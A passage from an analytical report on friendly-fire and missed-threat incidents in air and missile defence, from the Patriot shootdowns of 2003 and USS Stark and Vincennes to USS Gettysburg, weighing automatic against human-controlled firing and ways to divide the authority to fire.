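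The accounts of who fired also differ. Brookings cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses in which an operator approved the system's recommendation without independently examining the available information. The Washington Post describes an order to launch two missiles. But *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news report from NBC News Clone, quotes Central Command as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and violated procedure in doing so. That wording fits Hawley's account better than an operator's approval does.

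A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, and according to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight. According to White's father, cited in the rewritten NBC report, the interceptors hit less than ten seconds after White saw them launch. In that time the director would have had to notice the unintended launch, doubt a track that two batteries had reported and order the abort. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

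### Nine missiles and eleven engagements

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* gives Patriot a perfect record against ballistic missiles. Hawley calculated that 18 per cent of its engagements were false. Both claims are correct because the Army counted only shots at missiles, while Hawley counted all eleven engagements by American units.

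| Source | Iraqi missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft shot down | Patriot batteries deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | 9 (8 successes, 1 probable success) | 2 | Up to 40 American, 22 allied |
| U.S. Army | 9 (all destroyed) | 2 | 41 American, 13 allied |
| Hawley | 9 (all successful) | 2 | Not given |

The only difference over the missiles is that the Defense Science Board does not call the ninth a certain success, because too few other sensors observed it. The board also lists three friendly fire incidents instead of two, because it counts an American F-16's attack on a Patriot battery on 24 March. The pilot thought an enemy radar had targeted the aircraft. Hawley's 2017 account refers loosely to two false engagements out of eleven "ballistic missile engagements", although neither target was a ballistic missile and Patriot had labelled the Tornado as a different kind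 of missile. Neither the board nor the Army explains why their counts of allied batteries differ.

Central Command initially reported at least 10 interceptions out of 17 missiles fired at Kuwait, a figure the rewritten NBC report repeats. The later investigations put the number of interceptions at nine. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, so the remaining missiles were not necessarily Patriot failures.

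None of those nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. They were easier to hit because they were relatively slow and did not break up in flight, as the Scuds of 1991 had. But they had short ranges, and the coalition wanted to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical warheads, which made the task harder. Most of the interceptors were older PAC-2s. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that the coalition fired four PAC-3s, which destroyed two missiles.

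These successes show that Patriot could do its job. They are weaker evidence that it had to fire automatically, because the published summaries do not give the mode used for each missile or how many seconds remained.

### Weighing the causes

A British defence minister told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause (Caplin, 2004). The loss of the F/A-18 also had no single cause, but its causes were different.

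IFF failure explains much of the first shootdown. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. IFF failure explains less of the second shootdown, because if Patriot was tracking a missile that did not exist, a working transponder on a nearby aircraft would not necessarily have cleared the track.

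Software contributed to both incidents. Robert Riggs, a television reporter with a Patriot unit, said operators saw ballistic missiles that were not there and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. Once, a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. According to the U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), units in different places did not tell each other about such anomalies, and people in Patriot units knew little about the system's initial settings or how these affected the battle.

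Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces such accidents to how the military buys software. Contractors often work from requirements fixed years earlier, and operators can comment only in final testing, when the basic design is hard to change. Ding cites a Patriot failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The computer's time calculation lost precision the longer it ran, and after more than 100 hours the system searched the wrong area for a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. The correction reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

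A closer link between engineers and crews might also have exposed Patriot's weaknesses before 2003. But Hawley's account suggests that knowing about them would not have been enough, since the tests had already revealed misclassification and the Army had not acted on it.

The Army trained its crews to trust that software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army acknowledged that its officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills for tracking everything else in the sky had atrophied. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the reliance on rote drills. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses Patriot and the Navy's Aegis to illustrate how differently organisations can use similar technology, so automation does not make habits like the Army's inevitable.

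Most of these causes are linked to the assumption that there would be a heavy missile attack. Broad criteria, quick firing and trust in the software would have made more sense if dozens of missiles had been arriving, but there were more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile Patriot engaged. Planning for the worst before the war was reasonable, particularly given the fear of chemical warheads. Keeping the batteries in automatic mode is harder to defend by 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado was shot down. By then, commanders had seen that friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles and that a battery could shoot one down if the system misidentified it. The assumption does not explain the faulty transponder or the missing communications equipment, which would have been dangerous in any war with friendly aircraft overhead.

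### What more time would have prevented

The Tornado is the clearer case because the Patriot crew had time it did not use. The board expected the aircraft's descent to correct the label if the crew waited. Waiting would also have let the crew ask about the track through the neighbouring battery. If the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew could have lost its radar or its lives by waiting too long, but it could have used part of the minute to check the track again and still fired in time.

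More time with the same radar might not have saved the F/A-18, because lasting interference would have kept producing the same false track. A different sensor might have shown that the track was false, but the Defense Science Board found that the links for sharing and matching data between Patriot, surveillance aircraft and Aegis ships were inadequate.

The tactical director meant the order to create a pause, and it would have done so if making the launchers ready and permitting them to fire had been separate steps. Against a real ballistic missile the pause would have had to be very short, but a person would still have had to decide whether to fire.

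### Taking away the authority to fire

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. It fired no more interceptors, and luckily there were no more missiles to stop.

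The restriction therefore did no visible harm, but only because Iraq never tested it. Suppose it had applied from the first day, that Air Force controllers would have refused both mistaken shots, and that late permission would have let three of the nine missiles through. The rule would have been worth having only if a missed missile was less than two-thirds as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Few commanders would accept that judgement about a missile aimed at a crowded base. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place.

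Other changes were meant to improve decisions about whether to fire. The U.S. Army gave battalion command centres satellite radios, which connected them by voice and data to the headquarters that identifies tracks and authorises engagements. It also changed the software to classify objects better and match tracks from different sensors. Hawley reports that the Army added oversight of decisions to fire.

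The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. These measures take no time from a Patriot crew, because they take effect before a track appears on the crew's screen.

Training changed more slowly. Fourteen years after the 2003 incidents, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) reported on the development and validation of a trainer for crews' firing decisions in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*.

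The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot, and expected future wars to involve aircraft and missiles at the same time. In such a war, the extra control would protect friendly aircraft but use up time during the attacks for which the Army wanted automatic fire. According to Brookings, the Army later required manual control for shots at aircraft. That rule alone would not have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18, because Patriot had labelled both as missiles.

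## When crews decided: attacks stopped too late and friendly aircraft shot down

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, commanders moved the decision to fire from the batteries to people higher up. Human decisions have not always been as safe as this remedy assumes. Some crews that decided for themselves whether to fire let missiles hit their ship, and others shot down airliners or friendly jets.

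### USS Stark: eight minutes without a shot

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling the central Persian Gulf. The attack killed 37 sailors. The Department of the Navy (2018) has released much of its formal investigation, which reconstructs the attack minute by minute.

The ship's crew had plenty of notice. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the crew of an American surveillance aircraft reported a plane flying in the ship's general direction more than an hour before the attack, and assumed that it was Iraqi and friendly. At about 20:15 the captain told the tactical action officer to watch it closely. Another American ship radioed repeatedly that the plane was flying the kind of course that Iraqi pilots flew when attacking ships.

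| Local time | The Iraqi fighter | The Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 21:01 | Appears on the ship's radar | A sailor begins tracking it continuously |
| 21:03 | Is 80 km away | A petty officer asks to send a radio warning; the tactical action officer answers "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship at 60 km | Nobody in the combat information centre notices |
| 21:07 | Fires the first missile | The tactical action officer notices the turn, sends for the captain and orders warnings |
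| 21:08 | Fires the second missile | Two radio warnings go out; a sailor arms the chaff launchers |
| 21:09 | Is about 19 km away | Fire control radar locks on to the fighter; both missiles hit |

The tactical action officer had assumed the fighter would fly past, and the watch was preparing to collect data for a routine report about it. The petty officer asked to send the warning just before the ship came within range of an Exocet missile, which is nominally about 70 km. A lookout later saw a missile coming and raised the alarm. The message reached a sailor in the combat information centre but not the officer in charge there.

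The decision was slow, and much of the equipment was not ready. The Phalanx gun stayed in standby throughout the attack. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50 and had not returned. The weapons control console also had no operator, and when an officer finally went to take it over, the ship's second-in-command had to get up from the seat. The ship never turned to give its weapons a clear field of fire.

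Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it if the crew had used the system properly. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes him as saying that the ship would not have had to "absorb the first hit". The captain, Glenn Brindel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic mode it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The Phalanx that hit the battleship Missouri in 1991 later showed that automatic fire could endanger friends, but manual mode gives a ship no protection when nobody is at the console.

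Automatic mode might not have saved the Stark either. The gun had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since March. Even if the gun had worked, part of the ship could have blocked its fire.

The crew had about eight minutes between its own first radar contact and the first hit, and four after the fighter turned, although the headline of Brindel's interview gives a lack of time as the cause. Four minutes was enough to send a warning, call the captain and put someone at the gun. The most useful automation might have been an alarm for the turn. After the turn, the fighter's bearing from the ship hardly changed while its distance shrank, as happens with an object on a collision course. Software can detect that pattern without authority to fire.

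### Defences switched off and a drone nobody saw

On 14 July 2006 the Lebanese militia Hezbollah hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit with an anti-ship missile as the ship enforced a blockade off Lebanon, killing four sailors. Israel's military inquiry found that the crew had not switched on the ship's missile defences. Naval intelligence had not warned the crew that Hezbollah might have such a weapon, so nobody on board expected the attack.

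The Hanit's crew made the critical decision before there was any missile to judge, when they sailed without the defences running. A faster way to approve a shot would not have solved that problem. Intelligence staff had a gap in their knowledge of the enemy, much like a gap in a classifier's training data, and the ship's settings reflected it. An automatic mode could have responded while the crew were caught by surprise, but only if somebody had already switched it on.

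On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan. American officials first told reporters that the defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning at about the same time. Officials describing an early military assessment later said that the base had probably not detected the militia's drone at all, perhaps because it flew too low. They also said that the base had electronic jammers but no weapon for shooting drones down.

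If the first account is right, the crew failed to identify the drone, and a better way to tell the two drones apart might have prevented the attack. If the second is right, no sensor found the drone, so the crew had no time to respond, and neither a faster crew nor automatic mode could have engaged it. These statements came from officials speaking to the press about unfinished inquiries, so they are weaker evidence than the minute-by-minute record of the Stark.

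### USS Vincennes: a climbing airliner reported as descending

The attack on the Stark led to new rules of engagement for other American ships in the Gulf, which stressed that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fourteen months after the attack, on 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board.

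The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) puts the time from first detection to the decision to fire at 7 minutes and 5 seconds. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before that decision. The final decision took less than a minute once the aircraft was within about 19 km.

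American ships had standing instructions to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A sailor then reported an IFF reply in a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had set the interrogator to the distance of the airfield and had not adjusted it as the aircraft flew on, so the reply may have come from a military plane on the ground. The crew still treated the track as an F-14, although the ship received the military code only once and its main radar system showed only the airliner's civilian code.

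Rogers had permission to engage at about 37 km if the aircraft ignored warnings, but he waited because the ship had detected none of the emissions that would support the label. The aircraft did not answer the radio calls, and it was a few kilometres from the centre of its air corridor and 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure.

Rogers heard correct heights and distances until the aircraft was about 28 km away. Then a petty officer began to report that it was descending and speeding up. The petty officer's own console showed it climbing, and it was at about 4,000 metres when the ship fired. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed on the reports without checking them against the figures on his own console. Rogers was watching the gunboats on his main display and relied on what he heard. The order to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

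Medical experts advising the investigation suggested that the petty officer was already convinced an attack was under way and rejected data that did not fit. They called this "scenario fulfilment". Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the investigators could not establish that each had reached that view independently. In terms of the earlier sequential test, waiting gave the captain more evidence, but some of it came from people who already shared the belief. The radar's measurements would have corrected that belief, but they did not reach him.

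Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was. Crowe argued that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified track much as he would an F-14, and that an aircraft at 4,000 metres could still have attacked. Both officers defended the decision to fire, given what Rogers had been told. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for starting the gun battle and letting an airliner fly into it.

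If Crist was right, a glance at a console might have saved the airliner, but if Crowe was right, the more serious problem was the standard for firing, because the ship might have shot the airliner down even with an accurate report of its height. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction to label every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, which suggests that the standard needed attention either way.

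Aegis recorded the flight accurately and worked as designed. Crowe pointed out that the system had never been able to identify an aircraft's type. He recommended that the main display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. This small piece of automation would have saved time and improved accuracy, while leaving the decision with the captain.

Whether automatic fire would have done better depends on the rule. The hypothetical Aegis rule described earlier applied only to fast objects below 50 metres, so the system would not have fired at an airliner at 4,000 metres. Under a rule to fire at any aircraft from Iran that came close and did not answer calls, it would have shot the airliner down.

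### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752: a launcher pointing the wrong way

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were expecting retaliation.

Iran's accident investigators reported that the crew had moved its missile launcher and failed to realign it with north. The error was more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be coming towards the city from another direction. The operator tried to report the track to a command centre, but the message did not get through. The operator had orders not to fire without permission but fired anyway. A second missile followed about half a minute later.

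The first launch came less than a minute after the operator noticed the track. A commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which ran the battery, said the operator had only ten seconds to decide. That deadline came from the operator's mistaken belief that the object was a cruise missile, just as an airliner on the Vincennes's radar seemed urgent only because the crew took it for a fighter.

The Vincennes crew had accurate data available on the right display, but the Iranian operator would still have seen the wrong direction after studying the screen more carefully. A fully automatic launcher with the same alignment error would have worked from the same false course. Iran could have protected the flight by closing the airspace or by connecting the battery to people who knew the civilian traffic. A lock that prevented launches without permission would also have stopped this shot, but a failed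 radio link during a real attack would then have kept the battery from firing.

Iran investigated a shootdown by its own forces, and the governments of countries that lost citizens criticised its account as incomplete. In a separate investigation, a Canadian forensic team found no evidence that senior officials had planned the attack. The team blamed a series of failures by Iranian authorities, including the decision to leave the airspace open.

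### USS Gettysburg: two jets taken for cruise missiles

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea and shot one down. A year later the Navy released a 152-page investigation with many passages blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion among the ships and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake.

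Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The group had planned to train together at sea for ten days before deploying, but a shortage of refuelling ships cut this to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. It rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea three days before the shots.

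On the evening of 21 December, Greenwich time, the carrier launched strikes against the Houthis in Yemen. The cruiser had not helped plan them, and its crew did not properly understand when the aircraft would leave and return. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. An American official told TWZ that the carrier's strike group shot down two of each (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). The carrier's staff then assigned some of the returning strike aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object, Air Force Times reported.

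Several systems that should have identified the jets were unreliable. Link 16, the radio network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's IFF intermittently displayed old replies, failed to show encrypted Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies to the right tracks. The crew on watch did not know that it was failing, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a surveillance aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

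A new watch was taking over in the combat information centre as the two Super Hornets came back. Some of the crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The system listed the jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft and was approaching the carrier to land when its two crew members saw the cruiser launch a missile. They thought it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit, and rescuers recovered both. About a minute later the cruiser fired at the second jet. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The cruiser was also tracking a third Super Hornet as a target but did not fire at it.

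By then somebody had called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff had also noticed friendly markings on a track the ships had labelled a missile. But the officer running the group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. TWZ also reports that other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

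Despite the poor equipment, the investigation found that Hodges's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither reasonable nor prudent". Crews across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shots, according to findings quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The investigators also thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. The Navy had already relieved Hodges of command in January 2025.

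These findings describe the launches as the commanding officer's decision and do not attribute them to automatic mode. But the crew's trust in out-of-date or incomplete displays influenced that decision. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) lists excessive reliance on the ship's technology among the crew's failings. In this case, automation bias meant believing that the IFF and data link were working, and so reading far too much into a missing friendly reply.

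The investigation counted the deficient IFF among the circumstances of the decision. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the incident, which is hard to accept given its own account of the IFF and radar faults. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships and had led to software corrections. The Navy has spent more than $55 million on faults in Aegis since the incident.

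Automatic fire would not have protected against these faults. An automatic system that treated a fast inbound track without a friendly reply as a missile could have fired at both jets, and perhaps at the third. A slower procedure had a better chance of preventing the mistakes because other people in the group knew that aircraft were returning, and one call to the carrier might have been enough. But real cruise missiles had attacked the ships that night, and a crew that asked the carrier about every unknown track could have responded too late to one of them. An automatic warning that IFF replies had stopped arriving properly would have helped in both situations.

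### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

No published finding explains either of two friendly-fire incidents in the war with Iran. U.S. Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on the morning of 2 March, local time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Central Command did not name the weapon and said the cause was under investigation.

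The "air defences" that fired may have been one or more fighters rather than a missile battery on the ground. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that unnamed people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. A former Air Force pilot thought a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind would explain why all six aircrew survived. Central Command declined to comment on the suspicion. If the suspicion is correct, a pilot probably took part in the decision to fire and may have been close enough to see the American jets. It is unclear whether those jets were answering IFF.

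In the second incident, on 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman and its pilot ejected. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reported that Central Command's preliminary assessment attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The command said that Iranian drones and missiles had threatened ships and American forces in the area shortly before. Slayton adds that it is unclear whether a weapon struck the jet. A full investigation is under way.

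"Targeting" could describe an error by a pilot, by a controller who passed on a wrong identification, or by software that combined two tracks. Until the investigators report, this incident and the one in Kuwait are evidence that friendly aircraft are still at risk in crowded skies, but not evidence for or against automatic fire.

### Comparing the causes

| Case | Error | Time available | What the equipment provided | Main failures found or reported |
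|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Missed threat | 8 minutes from radar contact to impact | An accurate track of the fighter | The crew dismissed the threat and left weapons unready |
| Hanit, 2006 | Missed threat | Not the deciding factor | Little, with missile defences off | Intelligence staff and crew did not expect the missile |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Missed threat | None, if the base did not detect the drone | Probably no track | Probable failure of detection |
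| Vincennes, 1988 | False engagement | 7 minutes in all; under 1 minute at the end | Correct height and one misleading IFF reply | The crew reported a descent that was not happening |
| Flight 752, 2020 | False engagement | Under 1 minute | A false direction | Misaligned launcher, failed communications and firing without permission |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | False engagement | Enough, according to the investigation | Unreliable IFF and data links | Poor awareness, little joint training and no effective objection |
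| Kuwait, 2026 | False engagement | Not established | Not established | None yet |
| Hormuz, 2026 | Friendly fire, according to a preliminary finding | Not established | Not established | None yet |

Only the Stark's officers were slow to act, and they delayed because they expected the approaching flight to be harmless. The crews of the Vincennes and Gettysburg, like the Iranian operator, expected an attack and interpreted what they saw as one. They all held on to their first impression, as did many participants in the experiments on crew judgement.

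The Gettysburg and Vincennes cases weaken the claim that leaving the decision to people makes a defence safe. A person's main advantage over a rule is outside knowledge, but the Gettysburg's captain did not receive that knowledge in time, although it existed elsewhere in the group. The captain of the Vincennes looked for further evidence before he fired, but his crew gave him a false report.

A faster machine would have helped in few of these cases. It could have helped the Stark if the gun had been working and had a clear field of fire, and perhaps the Hanit if someone had turned the system on. In the three false engagements that were the subject of inquiries, firing sooner could only have removed the last chance to notice the mistake. Those crews lacked reliable information and a reason to question their first impression.

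The Stark and the Vincennes also show how a remedy for one error can encourage the opposite error. After 37 sailors died on the Stark because its crew waited, the Navy told its captains more firmly that they need not wait. The new rules made it easier for the Vincennes crew to act on the false report that the aircraft was descending, though they did not cause that report. Someone who studied only one of the incidents would favour firing sooner if it was the Stark and holding back if it was the Vincennes.

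### Why these cases give no error rate

The number of rows in the table does not show that crews shoot at the wrong aircraft more often than they miss attackers, because the table includes only incidents in which something went wrong. The Vincennes investigation mentions in passing that another ship, USS Halsey, had warned off an Iranian F-14 the day before. Nobody held a formal inquiry into that encounter, because the ship did not fire and was not harmed. Houthi forces had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg incident, according to Air Force Times. Every attack required crews to judge other tracks as well.

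Calculating an error rate requires the total number of decisions as well as the number of mistakes. Suppose crews make 20,000 decisions and get one in 2,000 wrong, while machines make 100 decisions and get one in 50 wrong. The crews cause ten disasters and the machines two. A list of disasters would make the crews look five times as dangerous, although the machines are 40 times as likely to get a decision wrong. With different totals, such a list could make the machines look more dangerous even if they were more accurate.

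The two errors also need separate totals. The missiles that hit the Stark belong in the total of hostile objects that a defence should stop, and the airliner that the Vincennes shot down belongs in the total of friendly and civilian aircraft that it should spare. When hostile objects are rare, even a very careful crew has more opportunities to shoot at a friendly or civilian aircraft than to miss an enemy.

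Inquiries also judge by different standards. Crowe defended the captain of the Vincennes by asking what was in his mind when he fired, while the Gettysburg investigators judged Captain Hodges's decision against everything he could have known. Hodges might have had a better defence under Crowe's standard, since he apparently believed he was firing at missiles. The correct height on the Vincennes's consoles would have counted heavily against the decision to fire if that inquiry had used the Gettysburg standard. A tally of "reasonable" and "unreasonable" shots would therefore partly reflect the standards investigators chose.

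The Vincennes's data tapes let investigators compare what the crew remembered with what the radar had measured. Navies would get better evidence by also examining such recordings from uneventful watches and successful defences. They could then count how often crews mislabelled a track, how often somebody corrected the label, and with how many seconds left.

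## Ways to divide the authority to fire

Commanders do not know those error rates when they have to decide who may fire. They can let the system fire by itself at one kind of threat and require human approval for another, restrict automatic fire to a particular place and period, or keep the power to stop a shot after launch.

### A mode for each kind of threat

The U.S. Army has long expected Patriot crews to treat ballistic missiles and aircraft differently. Guidance from 2002, which CSET quotes, made automatic engagement the default and stressed how little time a crew has to decide once the system classifies a target as a ballistic missile. Brookings reported that after the shootdowns of 2003, the Army required manual control for shots at aircraft. Published guidance describes only the usual arrangement, because each theatre adds its own rules of engagement and a commander can tighten the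 settings.

This split adds no delay against ballistic missiles and keeps a human decision for aircraft, but it works only if the system can tell missiles from aircraft. If it labels one aircraft in 1,000 a missile, that aircraft goes straight to automatic mode, and manual control protects only the other 999. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, having labelled both as missiles.

The split would be safer if the system could fire automatically only at tracks that had been above 30 km. At the most efficient launch angle, 45 degrees, a ballistic missile with launch speed v has a range of v²/g and a greatest height of v²/4g, so it climbs to about a quarter of its range. One fired from 200 km away reaches about 50 km, far higher than airliners and fighters fly. A mislabelled airliner would therefore never meet the height test. The rule would also rule out automatic fire at missiles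 launched from less than about 120 km away and those on unusually low paths. It could not have saved the Tornado if crews had still allowed automatic fire at anti-radiation missiles, which fly at the same heights as aircraft.

For aircraft, commanders can also vary how much evidence a crew needs before firing, through an order called the weapons control status. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. In the earlier example of twenty aircraft, crews under "weapons free" would destroy all four attackers and two friendly aircraft, while crews under "weapons tight" would spare the friendly aircraft but let one attacker through. The order does not slow an engagement if it arrives beforehand, but a battery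 that has lost contact with headquarters may keep following an outdated status.

### Limits and rules written before the attack

In its draft *Rolling text* (2025), the UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) called on states to adopt further limits on what a system can do by itself, covering the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements. The group had already asked for similar limits in its 2023 report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

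Limits on the area and duration of automatic fire reduce false engagements by putting fewer friendly aircraft at risk. Suppose twelve friendly aircraft an hour cross the area that a battery covers, and in automatic mode it would wrongly fire at 1 per cent of them. If the crew leaves automatic mode on all day, 288 aircraft pass and the battery fires at about three. If the crew uses it for only twenty minutes, four aircraft pass. If the crew also restricts it to a quarter of the sky, only one aircraft is at risk, and the expected number of false engagements is 0.01.

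The drawback of limiting automatic fire to a chosen sector and period is that the system misses threats outside them. Somebody also has to notice the attack and switch the mode on, which the crew of the Israeli corvette Hanit never did. Limiting the number of engagements stops a software fault from destroying one friendly aircraft after another, but a system limited to eight shots would need permission to keep firing in the middle of an attack by twenty drones.

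Aegis doctrine statements combine several such limits in a rule written in advance, so they add no delay once an object appears. Testing a rule on past traffic shows how many friendly aircraft it would have hit, but the result holds only while traffic stays the same. On the night USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, the carrier's staff had given returning strike aircraft a new task, and a rule tested on the old flight plan might not have allowed for the change. Each rule therefore needs an expiry time and a named officer who hears about changes to the flight plan.

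*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) defends this way of working in general. It argues that demanding human control over a machine's actions amounts to micromanagement and becomes a handicap as machines grow more capable. It proposes that commanders exercise command instead, by setting the purpose, the acceptable risk and the constraints and leaving the execution to the machine, as many Western armies say they do with junior officers. The comparison with junior officers has a weakness, which the paper partly acknowledges when it finds that machines can meet several principles of this style of command only in some contexts. A junior officer who understands an order's purpose can see when following it would defeat that purpose, whereas a doctrine statement applies to everything that fits its conditions, including an airliner that nobody anticipated.

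### Checks just before and just after launch

A commander can also require independent confirmation from another sensor. Suppose a radar and a camera each recognise 95 per cent of attackers and wrongly label 5 per cent of friendly aircraft hostile, and their errors are unrelated. If the system fires only when both label a target hostile, it fires at 0.25 per cent of friendly aircraft instead of 5 per cent, but it misses about 10 per cent of attackers instead of 5 per cent. The benefit shrinks if the errors are related, as they may have been when two Patriot batteries agreed before the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

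The commander also has to decide whether the system should fire if the confirmation does not arrive in time. If it holds fire, an enemy can protect an attacker by jamming the camera's data link. If it fires, the confirmation requirement gives no protection when the link fails.

Launching first and deciding while the interceptor is in flight avoids some of the delay. The supersonic sea-skimming missile in the earlier example is 18.6 km away when automated processing ends. An interceptor launched then meets it about 10 seconds later, 9.3 km from the ship. The crew has those 10 seconds to abort, compared with 16 if it had judged the missile before launching. In return, the crew has about 6 seconds after the first interception to check the result and launch again.

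Each abort wastes an interceptor and drops debris. The method also requires a working radio link to the interceptor, and it doesn't work for guns, because nobody can stop a shell after it is fired. It helps only if the operator notices the launch and doubts the target within seconds, which the Patriot tactical director in 2003 did not do. Designers could reverse the default, so that the system launches automatically but the interceptor destroys itself unless a person confirms the target during its flight. An enemy who jammed the link could then make every interceptor destroy itself.

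Reversible measures allow a crew to act on weak evidence. It can radio a warning, repeat the IFF query, turn the ship to clear the guns' field of fire or ready a launcher. These steps add little delay if the crew takes them while it is still judging the track. USS Stark would have sent its warning about five minutes earlier if it had acted on the petty officer's first request. But a crew may read too much into the response, or the lack of one. The airliner that USS Vincennes shot down did not answer the ship's radio calls, which made it seem more threatening. Some measures also have side effects. The chaff that the battleship Missouri released in 1991 drew fire from another ship's Phalanx.

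A commander can accept the loss of an uncrewed system. The earlier calculation of firing thresholds showed that a cheap drone defending only itself should hold fire in almost every doubtful case. Suppose 100 unidentified aircraft approach an uncrewed radar boat over several months, and five are hostile. Firing at all of them would destroy 95 friendly aircraft, whereas holding fire would lose at most five boats. That reasoning doesn't hold if a crewed ship relies on the boat for early warning. Losing a radar boat stationed 20 km ahead of the ship could shorten the crew's warning of the supersonic missile by 22 seconds. The commander would have to count those seconds as part of the boat's value.

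### How the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis

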